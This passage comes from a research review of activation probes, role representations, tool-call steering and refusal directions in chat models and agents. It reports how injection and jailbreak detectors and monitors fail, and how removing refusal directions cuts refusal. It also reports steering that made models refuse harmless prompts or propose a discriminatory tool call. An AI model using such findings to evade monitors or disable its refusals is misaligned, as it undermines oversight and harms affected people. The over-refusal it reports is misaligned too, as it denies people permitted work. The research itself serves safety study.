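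Userness also predicted success in a regression that controlled for the role the surrounding text claimed. An increase in Userness from 20% to 40% multiplied the odds of success by about 3.3. This is better evidence than the comparison of writing styles because the words at the measured tokens never change. However, the surrounding text could affect Userness and the model's behaviour separately. Only an intervention along the probe's direction could show whether the role representation causes the behaviour.

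For the system role, position had a stronger effect than the tag. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at token 100. The inserted prompt's Systemness was about 5%, while that of untagged text at the very start was close to 100%. In a separate set of 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, the ratio of Systemness to Userness helped to predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow, and was a better predictor than the number of tokens.

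### Coverage beyond the formatting tokens

A role tag changes activations at the words after it, so a dictionary's training data needs to include text inside the right tags as well as the tags themselves. Suppose 20 of a conversation's 1,000 tokens are formatting tokens. Training the dictionary on plain text and isolated tags would cover those 20 tokens, but not how the tags affect the other 980.

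The style of a text does not always match its role tag. A tool result may contain a web page, and a user may paste a model's earlier reply into a question. If every role in the training data has its own typical style, researchers cannot tell from that data whether a probe responds to the tag or to the style.

Tags can change how neighbouring text is tokenized. In gpt-oss, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so its first word has no space before it. The tokenizer has separate entries for "The" with and without a leading space. Ye and colleagues found that the version without a space strongly raises CoTness by itself, while the version with a space does not. Tokenizing plain text before pasting it into a template would miss this difference.

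### Attack detection with matched controls

If all the attacks use one template and all the harmless examples use another, a detector can also learn to recognise the template instead of the attack. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, avoided this by putting 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless documents in the same template. Each prompt had the same system message and one user turn, with the same labels for the task and the external content. They recorded the harmless activations again in this template because changing the template can change activations.

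One of the five detection methods tested on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B was a role probe based on Ye and colleagues' method. The probe was fitted on 630 documents and validated on 70. It reads layer 20 in Qwen and layer 16 in Gemma, and averages Systemness over up to 16 tokens of the external content.

Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless example. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

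| Attacks compared with the same 1,000 harmless documents | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Unsuccessful attacks | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| All attacks | 0.707 | 0.770 |

The difference between 0.822 and 0.631 means that successful attacks stand out from harmless documents more than unsuccessful ones do. It is not the effect of template matching, since all these figures use template-matched controls. Gupta and Tembey caution that comparing these figures with their older Systemness results would not isolate that effect either, because the exact configuration of the earlier probe is no longer available.

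Gupta and Tembey label this use of role probes "exploratory". They measured Systemness in a user message, whereas Ye and colleagues measured the Userness of commands in tool results. Gupta and Tembey also replaced some failed attacks with successful variants that presented the embedded instruction as authoritative. This framing may raise Systemness by itself, which complicates the comparison between successful and unsuccessful attacks. The variants make up 7% of the successful attacks on Qwen and 41% of those on Gemma. Since the gap between successful and unsuccessful attacks is much larger in Qwen, the variants are unlikely to explain most of it there.

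Two of the other methods use the last token of the prompt, a formatting token. PIShield is trained to distinguish prompts with an injection from clean ones. The other, based on work by Dong and others (2026), is trained to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contains an injection.

| Probe | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
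| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Dong and others' method | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield is better at detecting failed attacks, while the other probe is better at detecting successful ones. A probe's position therefore doesn't determine what it detects. The two probes also use different layers and training data, and this comparison doesn't show which of those differences matters most.

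Paired conversations can share more than the chat template. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses deception pairs in which the two conversations differ only in the persona that the system prompt sets, so a difference in probe score at the same word must come from the context.

### Chat roles as a hidden shortcut

Differences between roles can inflate a score even within a single template. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used tools that turn an activation into a short written description, and generated one for every token, including the formatting tokens. Another model then judged whether each description mentioned the threat an auditor was looking for.

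In 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, a simple classifier that used only each token's chat role, section and position predicted which tokens would have a relevant description better than any of 13 measurements of the model's computation. Position alone was a much worse predictor than all three features together.

On a dataset of honest and deceptive transcripts, one attention measurement reached an AUROC of 0.717 when the researchers pooled tokens from all transcripts, but averaged only 0.510 within individual transcripts. The pooled score came from a separation between chat roles, so anyone evaluating a probe on conversations should also report its accuracy within each role. A high overall score may only show that the probe separates user text from assistant text.

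The results also test whether large activations are informative. On this dataset and for three of four models that concealed a secret word, the best single measurement ranked a token with massive activations first in every transcript, but the description of that token was never relevant.

### Last token, every token or an average

A safety probe has to turn the activations of a whole conversation into one score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines the main options. A last-token probe uses only the final position. A mean probe averages over all tokens, and a max probe takes the highest score. A rolling-mean probe averages over short windows and takes the highest average. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

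For example, in a conversation of 1,000 tokens, ten consecutive tokens might score 8 because they contain a harmful request, while the others score −1. The mean is −0.91, so a mean probe with a threshold of zero misses the request. The maximum and the best ten-token average are both 8. In a harmless conversation where one stray token scores 8 and the others score −1, the maximum is also 8, but the best ten-token average is −0.1.

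A last-token probe on a complete chat prompt may depend entirely on one formatting token. A few turn markers have little influence on a mean probe. A max probe is the most vulnerable to formatting tokens, because a single marker that scores high for reasons unrelated to harm would trigger it in every conversation.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes that read the last token of the prompt and were trained on plain harmful and harmless requests. The table also includes a sequence model trained on the same data, which learned how activations change over the user's text. The harmless requests in the test resemble unsafe ones.

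| Model | Plain harmful requests detected | Same requests in jailbreaks detected | Harmless requests flagged | Jailbreaks detected by sequence model | Harmless requests flagged by sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

Larger probes did not reliably detect more jailbreaks. Increasing the probe's width from 64 to 1,024 raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3.

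Doda then applied the last-token probe to earlier tokens. In every missed jailbreak where the original request could still be located, the probe scored high somewhere in that request. Doda takes this as evidence that the unsafe content is visible earlier but no longer at the end. However, using the highest score over the whole prompt flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless request, so a high score at some token is weak evidence of harm.

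The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores at other positions may not mean the same thing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that, for directions learned from last tokens, taking the highest score over all tokens was worse than reading the last token in every comparison. The paper attributes this to poor transfer between positions and leaves open whether a direction trained on all tokens would do better.

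Doda's sequence model learned from many positions in the user's text, and it recovered 90 to 95% of the missed jailbreaks. Prompt length may explain part of this recovery, because a jailbreak adds text to the original request and longer prompts tended to get higher scores in five of the six groups that Doda checked. Harmless requests inside equally long text would be a useful control.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) found that probes classified toxic messages better when they learned which tokens and layers to use than when they relied on a fixed position. Its best probe reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 84.5%, compared with 77.8% for a method based on the model's output scores.

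### Formatting tokens as a place to read

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) trained linear probes at 20 relative positions between the user's request and the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would refuse. The probes' performance rose sharply at the end. At the first token of the model's reasoning, the AUROC was between 0.840 and 0.948, while a classifier that used only the text of that token was close to chance. Much of the information about whether the model will refuse is therefore present before it writes any visible reasoning. As in the refusal experiments, either the position at the end of the prompt or the formatting could explain the rise.

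The method in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the formatting tokens that normally start an assistant turn into the middle of a reply and applies a probe there. In every model family and at every layer, these probes had higher training accuracy than probes at the last token the model had written, and in many layers their accuracy was close to 100%.

The last word of the reply and the inserted tokens both come after the same harmful or harmless text, but the inserted tokens have two advantages. They are the same in every example, while the last word varies in ways unrelated to harm. They also give the model extra positions at which to process the text. The comparison needs the same control as the refusal experiments, with ordinary tokens in place of the formatting tokens. It also needs accuracy on new examples, since training accuracy does not measure how well a probe generalises.

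A probe can also work at positions other than a formatting token. Latent Guard, for example, reads the last token of the user's request. The training data has to match whichever position a researcher chooses.

### Longer conversations

Length is a particular problem for averages. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations with several turns, but the tests included prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

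| Probe | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention in training, highest scores in use | 8.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

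The mean probe fails on long prompts because the request is a small part of the text. If a request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, raising the score of each of its tokens by 1,000 raises the mean by only 0.11. A probe that uses the highest scores instead finds every long attack but flags 44% of the long harmless prompts. The windowed probe avoids both problems without long training examples.

Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Changing how a probe combines scores can therefore make up for some gaps in its training data. This helped less with multi-turn attacks, where the windowed probe missed 26.3% even though its training data included such attacks. Extra turns add formatting tokens and also spread the harmful intent over several messages, and the test does not separate these effects.

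### Giving every transcript the same ending

Another way to transfer a probe is to make new transcripts resemble its training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model makes a statement it believes to be false. Of the 163,016 transcripts in their dataset, 76% come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as whether the model answered accurately.

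To monitor agents, they add a similar question after every tool call and supply the answer themselves, "Yes." in one version and "No." in the other. They then subtract one version's probe score from the other's. Both versions have the same history, so an offset that the unfamiliar history adds equally to both scores cancels out.

The best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of agent tasks, although few of the training transcripts contained reasoning. This is good evidence that a probe can transfer from mostly artificial conversations to agents when the final turn has a familiar form. It is weaker evidence about which token position is best, because probe size and position change together: the smaller probes use only the last token before the end-of-turn marker, while the larger ones use all tokens of the final user and assistant turns.

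On the longer agent tasks, adding a general question caused false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. Adding a question as a new user message also makes the templates of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3, like that of Qwen3, remove the agent's earlier reasoning. The researchers kept this reasoning for Kimi K3, so the history available to a probe can differ between models even when the question is the same.

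## Studies of tool calls and tool results

Much of an agent's output is text for software to read. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two open-weight models on five benchmarks and divided each model's output tokens into reasoning, messages and tool calls.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Tool-call tokens | Reasoning tokens |
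|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | off | 87.8–98.2% | none |
| Qwen3.6-27B | off | 70.4–81.6% | none |
| Qwen3.6-27B | on | 50.8–63.7% on four of the five benchmarks | 29.0–40.7% |
| Gemma4-31B | on | up to 48.2% | 45.8–67.6% |

A high share doesn't mean the calls were useful. On one benchmark, Gemma with reasoning off tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95.4% of those attempts failed.

Few of the tokens in a tool call are formatting tokens. If the function name and arguments between Qwen3's two tool-call markers take 300 tokens, the markers make up 2 of 302, or 0.7%. A dictionary for agents therefore has to handle the text of the call as well as the markers. It also has to handle tool results. On average, the new input added each turn, which includes these results, had 1.5 to 7.3 times as many tokens as the model wrote.

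### Whether to call a tool

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied what makes a model write the marker that opens a tool call. They tested seven models, mainly Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. Each prompt offers a tool for writing files and gives the model a coding task. The prompts come in pairs that differ in a single verb, with one asking the model to "write" or "build" a function and the other asking it to "discuss" or "review" the same function. The researchers kept 500 pairs in which the model opened a call for the first prompt and answered in text for the second, so the perfect contrast results from this selection.

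With reasoning off, Qwen's template adds an empty reasoning block after the role name, so the last prompt token is still a formatting token and is the same in the "write" and "discuss" prompts. Gong and colleagues copied the activation at one position and layer from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt and let the model continue. Copying had its effect at the verb in early layers and at the last prompt token in later layers. At layer 24, copying the last token's activation made the model open a tool call for all 200 test prompts that had asked only for discussion.

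They then used 300 training pairs to compute the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt at this layer and position. Adding this tool-call vector to the "discuss" prompts raised the opening marker's logit, its score before the model converts scores to probabilities, from 25.11 to 32.50. Subtracting it from the "write" prompts lowered the logit from 32.28 to 24.80. These changes are close to the original gap of 7.17 between the two kinds of prompt, so the vector has about the same effect as changing the verb.

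The vector also worked on other tasks, though less reliably in long conversations.

| Test on Qwen3-8B | Text replies changed to calls by adding the vector | Calls changed to text replies by subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, databases and email (vector rescaled) | 100% | 100% |
| Requests with no instruction verb | not tested | 93.1% |
| Telecom support conversations | 70.0% | 36.7% |

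The support conversations contained 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions in these conversations, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. In other models, the effects of adding and subtracting the vector were sometimes very unequal. In Qwen3.5-4B, subtracting it stopped 88.4% of calls in the support conversations, but adding it produced calls in only 7.5% of the cases where the model had answered in text.

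### What "shaped by suppression" means

Gong and colleagues argue that the system prompt already makes a tool call likely, and that verbs such as "discuss" suppress the call rather than verbs such as "write" triggering it. They removed parts of the system prompt and measured the probability of the marker that opens a tool call, both for neutral verbs such as "handle" and for verbs of discussion.

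| Contents of the system prompt | Neutral verb | Verb of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| Everything except the tool's description | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Everything except the instructions on call format | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| Only the instructions on call format | 100.0% | 99.5% |

They used transcoders to find the source of the difference inside the model. A transcoder is similar to a dictionary, but it rewrites the output of an MLP as a sum of learned features. In layers 20 to 23, features more active for "discuss" contributed about twice as much to the gap between the prompts as features more active for "write". Many of the "discuss" features oppose the tool-call vector, so adding the vector largely cancels a signal that no tool is needed.

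Setting five of these features to zero made the model open a call for 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts, with the wording unchanged. This shows that suppression occurs, but how much of the whole effect it accounts for depends on the baseline. When the user's turn contained the task but no verb, the model called the tool in 32.3% of cases. From that baseline, "write" raises the rate by 68 percentage points and "discuss" lowers it by 32. With neutral verbs as the baseline, "discuss" has a much larger effect than "write".

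Steering can change how often a model calls a tool without much effect on which tool it calls. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that steering along one direction moved the call rate of five models from near zero to near one. The models still mostly called a suitable tool, such as a calculator for arithmetic problems.

### Which tool to call

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how models choose between tools. For each tool, they averaged the last prompt token's activation over two or three example requests. They predicted the tool for a new request by finding the closest of these averages. To change the choice from one tool to another, they added a multiple of the difference between the two tools' averages.

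The experiment covered all 210 ordered pairs of 15 invented tools on eight chat models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The edit switched the call to the target tool in 56 to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. Without the edit, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs.

In these tests, the prompt ends with a partial JSON answer that stops at the quotation mark before the tool's name. The last prompt token is therefore ordinary punctuation, and the model cannot choose whether to make a call. Researchers can still read the choice of tool from the activation at that token, and can change the choice by intervening there.

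At the last layer, the edit changes only the first token that the model writes, so it cannot switch a call from *get_weather* to *get_news*, which start with the same token. Because of shared first tokens, at most 165 of the 210 pairs can be switched, and the edit switched 161 to 163 of them in the three best models. On ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces, the edit usually moved the call to the right subject area but to the right tool in only about a third of pairs.

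Wu and colleagues also tested whether their direction only raises the score of the target's name, by removing the part of the direction that lies along the output weights for the tool names. This left at most 2 successful switches out of 210 at the last layer, but 92 to 100% of the switches remained in the middle layers where steering had its largest advantage. Part of the choice therefore exists before the model prepares to write the name.

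In the Gemma and Llama base models too, the tool whose average activation was closest to the activation at the end of the prompt was often the right one, although these models wrote tool calls poorly. So a model doesn't need chat training to have information about the right tool at that point. But this information may be only the subject of the request, because a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a text into one vector, identified the tool about as well from the request alone.

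A test on airline tools gives better evidence that the vectors represent a choice between tools, because these tools share one subject. Steering switched the chosen tool in 52% of pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B. The vectors therefore contain more than a broad topic, but they may still reflect wording, since a request to cancel a flight uses different words from a request to book one.

The readout is not yet reliable enough to direct an agent. On 20 airline tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the tool each model called with the one the readout predicted. The change in task success ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points across five models. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) also reports that results from simple two-way choices did not carry over to its tests with many tools.

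### Whether a tool is needed

In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the highest probe accuracy in this literature. They trained a linear probe on the last prompt token at layer 18 of three Qwen2.5 models to separate requests that need a tool from those that don't, and obtained AUROCs between 0.9989 and 0.9996. Yet the models failed to call a tool in over 80% of the cases where one was needed.

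The probe therefore can't be detecting the model's decision. Its labels record whether a tool is necessary, not whether the model uses one. A probe that detected the decision would give low scores to the many requests for which the model fails to make a call.

It is less clear whether the probe detects the need for a tool or only the topic of the request. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.50. This shows that the probe didn't succeed by fitting arbitrary labels, but a probe that recognised topics would also fail with shuffled labels. If most requests that need a tool ask for searches or translations, and those that don't are general conversation, a probe could separate them by wording alone. The directions for code, mathematics, search and translation also differed, with similarities between 0.03 and 0.42.

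A researcher could run the sentence-encoder comparison from Wu and colleagues on the same requests. They could also keep each request unchanged and remove the relevant tool from the system prompt. The probe's score should fall if it detects that a call is possible, but would stay the same if it detects only the topic. To test whether the probe detects the decision to call a tool, the researcher could take only requests that need one and check whether the score predicts which requests lead to a call.

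The direction has some effect on behaviour. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding it raised the probability of tokens that indicate a tool call by 5.5 percentage points, while adding a random direction lowered it by 0.2. The full ASA method selects a vector for the request's subject area, adds it when a probe predicts with high confidence that a tool is needed, and subtracts it when the probe predicts with high confidence that none is. This raised the F1 score for tool use from 0.18 to 0.50 and lowered the rate of unnecessary calls from 15% to 5%.

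### Tool markers and the position before the reply

These three studies mainly read and change the model's internal state at the last prompt token, before the model has written any part of a call. Their results therefore mainly concern the position from which the model predicts its next token. This position holds a formatting token in Gong and colleagues' experiments and a quotation mark in Wu and colleagues' synthetic tests. The model's choice can be read and steered in both cases, so doing so doesn't require a formatting token.

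Gong and colleagues' prompts include instructions on call format, with an example that shows the opening and closing tool markers. Without these instructions, the model almost never wrote the opening marker. When the model was about to make a call, three attention heads in later layers attended more to the format instructions and less to the rest of the system message. A transcoder feature in the MLP of layer 34 responded to the boundaries of tool descriptions and raised the score of the opening marker. When the researchers restored this feature's "write" activation in the "discuss" prompts, the model opened a call in 37.0% of cases, compared with 6.5% for a control feature.

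The model therefore uses information from the format instructions, but the experiment removed both the sentences and the markers in them. It also counted only calls that opened in one way. A better test would keep the sentences, replace the markers with ordinary words, and count calls that begin with the replacement. If the tool-call vector also raised the score of the replacement word, it would represent a decision to act, regardless of which token opens the action.

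There is still a gap in the research on the markers around tool results. To address it, an experimenter would need to change the activations at those markers after the tool returns its result and compare the effect with that of the same change at ordinary words in the result.

### Refusal when the harmful step is a tool call

The refusal experiments described earlier used single requests in chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether the same kind of direction still works when the model can call tools. They wrote harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with one version for plain chat and matching versions with tools. Fixed rules flagged a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected data or left out a required authorisation.

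In a study of five models, researchers used the difference in each model's activations between harmful and harmless chat requests, measured at the last prompt token, as a direction. They then ran the tool version of a harmful request and set the activation along this direction to its value in the chat version.

| Model | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Similarity of chat and tool directions | Unsafe calls removed by restoring the chat value | Unsafe calls replaced by a safe call |
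|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 0.74 | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.7% | 0.77 | 20% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 22.9% | 0.21 | 13% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.2% | 0.80 | 90% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 9.8% | 0.39 | 34% | 6% |

Low activation along the chat direction still predicted unsafe calls in every model, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. The direction was much less useful for preventing them. Restoring the activation to its chat value left most unsafe calls in place in four of the models, and where it prevented them, the model usually made no call at all. The figures for Gemma and Command R come from few cases, because these models made unsafe calls on only 12 to 13% of the prompts.

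Two results also cast doubt on whether this is the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate in chat for three models but raised the rate from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. Only the Command R direction passed Arditi and colleagues' check that removing a direction has little effect on a model's predictions on harmless prompts. Part of the failure in tool use may therefore come from a poor choice of direction.

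The refusal direction may also reflect whether the model calls a tool more than whether the request is safe. At the last prompt token, the model can begin either a refusal in words or a tool call, so anything that favours words will reduce unsafe calls, whether or not it represents refusal. In Mistral and Llama, steering strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90% of the calls on harmless requests. An experimenter could test this explanation by extracting Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector from the same model and removing the part of the refusal direction that lies along it. If the remainder no longer stopped unsafe calls, the original effect came from suppressing calls in general.

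In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), steering three fine-tuned agents with probe directions made them refuse harmful tasks more often, but two of them also refused harmless tasks more often.

### Harmfulness remains readable, but refusal changes

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, and presented each request as ordinary chat or as a task with tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models had tools and were told to use them. Describing the tools but asking for an answer in prose produced 23 to 62% of that drop.

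A harmfulness direction derived from chat prompts separated harmful from harmless requests in the tool prompts with an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913, compared with 0.811 to 0.947 on chat prompts. The models therefore still represent harmfulness when they have tools, and the chat direction partly captures that representation. However, the direction derived from the tool prompts had a similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71 to the chat direction. Sampling noise can't explain this difference, because directions from separate halves of the requests had similarities of at least 0.94.

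Rodríguez and colleagues also compared requests with the same harmfulness score and found that the models refused less often when tools were present. They conclude that a model with tools needs a stronger harm signal before it refuses. This fits the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in chat. The comparison of scores is less secure than the transfer result. Adding tools shifts activations along the harm direction about as much as along random directions, so equal scores may not mean that the model represents two requests as equally harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues also had to judge refusal differently in the two settings. They used a classifier for text and looked for the harmful function call when tools were present.

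Researchers can also learn a direction directly from harmful tool calls. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sampled several responses to each harmful request and recorded how often they contained a harmful call. They then computed the direction in which the last prompt token's activation varied with that frequency. In one example, Ministral-3-14B refused to exclude job candidates from state schools or poor neighbourhoods. With the direction added, it proposed a tool call that applied this filter.

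Bonás and colleagues reduced harmful calls in Arabic by about 22 percentage points in Llama-3.1 8B by steering the opposite way, using a direction learned from five other languages. A direction learned from tool calls can therefore generalise to a new language. The researchers changed the activations at all tokens of the prompt and the response, so the experiment doesn't show where the decision is located.

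### Instructions that arrive in a tool result

Gupta et al. and Rodríguez et al. both put the harmful request in the user's message, so neither tests whether a chat direction works on an instruction inside a tool result. The role probes in the previous section can help predict whether a model will follow injected text, but they measure which role the text resembles, not whether the model is about to refuse.

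A direction for harmful content may not be suited to detecting unsafe tool use. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, distinguish the two and define unsafe tool use to include acting without permission or following an instruction from the wrong source. To isolate one form of it, they used pairs of agent transcripts with the same messages and final call, but removed information from the called tool's description in one transcript of each pair. At the last token, a direction learned from other pairs scored the unsafe transcript higher in up to 98% of pairs. When they made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called, the ranking was near chance.

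The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were almost perpendicular in both chat models that Jiao and Anderson compared. Each direction was also worse at ranking pairs of the other kind. Their detector, which uses Qwen3-4B's internal activations, reached an F1 score of 76.9%, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results can contain injected instructions. The score fell to 56.2% when they left AgentDojo out of the training data, so examples of other agent risks were a poor substitute for AgentDojo examples.

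An experiment on refusal should vary an instruction's content and source independently. The instruction could be harmful, such as one to leak medical records, or harmless in itself, such as one to send a meeting summary to an extra address. The same wording would appear in either the user's message or a tool result, with the same tools available each time. A direction in the model's activations that represents harmful content should be active for the medical records instruction in both places. Only a direction that also reflects the source's authority should be active for the harmless instruction when it appears in a tool result.

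Gemma 4 would suit the intervention because, in its template, the marker that closes the tool result is the last token before the reply. The experimenter would end the tool result with a neutral sentence, then restore the chat refusal value at the closing marker in one run and at the last word of that sentence in another. In each run, the experimenter would count the calls that the injected text asks for and the calls that the user's own task requires. If restoring the value at the marker stopped more of the injected calls than restoring it at the word, and didn't affect the user's calls, the marker would have a role in refusing injected instructions. If both kinds of call stopped, the direction would only be controlling whether the model calls a tool.

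## Sparse autoencoders trained with and without chat data

Testing the coverage claim requires two dictionaries that differ only in whether their training data included formatting tokens. Several groups have trained dictionaries on web text and on chat data, and those trained on chat data usually do better on conversations. The reason is harder to establish, because chat data often includes a template but also differs from web text in topic and style and contains text written by models.

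### Two dictionaries for one small chat model

In 2024, researchers made an early comparison of this kind on the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code, and another on the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens at layer 13 of 24. The researchers formatted the conversations with Qwen's chat template in the usual way and wrapped each Pile document in the same template as if it were a user's instruction.

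| Dictionary | Variance missed on chat | Active latents on chat | Variance missed on the Pile | Active latents on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on chat | 18.8% | 57 | 25.9% | 71 |
| Trained on the Pile | 24.6% | 75 | 19.2% | 63 |

Each dictionary misses about 6 percentage points more variance on the other's type of text than the dictionary trained on that text does, and it uses more latents. The difference is much larger for refusal. The researchers computed the refusal direction $r$ at the last prompt token, chose the $k$ latents whose activation differed most between harmful and harmless requests, and measured how well those latents' directions $d_j$ could rebuild it:

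$$\text{error}(k) = \min_{c_1,\dots,c_k} \frac{\big\lVert r - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j d_j \big\rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to outperform a single latent from the chat dictionary. The top chat latent activated on the formatting tokens after harmful requests. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction instead activated on harmful subject matter in general, often at words such as "bomb".

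The Pile dictionary was also trained with the chat template, so a missing template can't explain this result. Two of its three most important latents for this task were active on formatting tokens, but they didn't clearly distinguish harmful requests from other text. The Pile lacked harmful requests in front of those tokens. A dictionary can therefore have latents that are active on the turn markers and still miss what a chat model represents there.

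However, the two datasets probably didn't contain equal numbers of formatting tokens. A long document in one user turn has fewer of them per thousand tokens than a conversation with several short turns. Training on more template tokens, as well as on requests, may have helped the chat dictionary.

The researchers also trained two dictionaries on the base model, using the same text and formatting. The base-model dictionary trained on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile. For this task, the training text mattered more than which model the activations came from. A dictionary trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also beat the Pile dictionary, so the advantage doesn't depend on model-written replies.

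For the steering test, the researchers took from each dictionary the latent closest to the refusal direction and removed its direction from every layer and position. On 100 harmful requests, removing the chat latent lowered refusal more than removing the Pile latent, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The result comes from one very small model and one training run per dataset, and the researchers did not measure the effect on the model's general abilities.

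That check matters when steering with latents. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened one refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. At the lower of two settings, the model refused 90.7% of unsafe prompts in one test set, up from 58.3%, but it also refused 40.6% of safe prompts, up from 6.0%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.8% to 58.6% at the lower setting and to 36.0% at the higher one. Strengthening a latent may do more damage than removing one, but a change in refusal alone doesn't show that a latent represents only refusal.

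### Fine-tuning Gemma Scope on chat data

Training a dictionary from scratch takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to adapt a released one to conversations. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Google had trained on the activations of base models. They further trained the dictionaries for layers 12 to 16 of Gemma 2 2B on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

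They then passed harmful and harmless requests through the dictionaries and computed the refusal direction from the reconstructions. Its cosine similarity to the true direction was 0.86 with the original dictionaries and 0.98 with the fine-tuned ones. A reconstructed direction with similarity $s$ leaves a share of $1 - s^2$ of the true direction's squared length unexplained, even after the best rescaling. Fine-tuning therefore reduced this share from about 26% to 4%.

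Yeo and colleagues also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured its prediction loss. In the table, the numbers in brackets are the losses of the unmodified model.

| Layer | Plain text (2.859), original | Plain text, fine-tuned | Model's replies (0.299), original | Model's replies, fine-tuned | Harmful prompts with chat tokens (5.646), original | Harmful prompts with chat tokens, fine-tuned |
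|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.139 | 3.005 | 0.424 | 0.331 | 5.635 | 5.792 |
| 13 | 3.173 | 3.075 | 0.464 | 0.335 | 5.563 | 5.719 |
| 14 | 3.150 | 3.188 | 0.478 | 0.328 | 5.500 | 5.677 |
| 15 | 2.987 | 2.934 | 0.445 | 0.321 | 5.365 | 5.625 |
| 16 | 3.053 | 2.984 | 0.427 | 0.327 | 5.583 | 5.708 |

After chat training, the dictionaries could still handle web text, where the loss changed little and fell in four of the five layers. On the model's own replies, the original dictionaries added an average of 0.149 to the loss and the fine-tuned ones added 0.029, a reduction of about 80%. Yeo and colleagues consider this difference unimportant for their study because they search for refusal latents in the prompt, but it would matter to anyone studying what the model writes.

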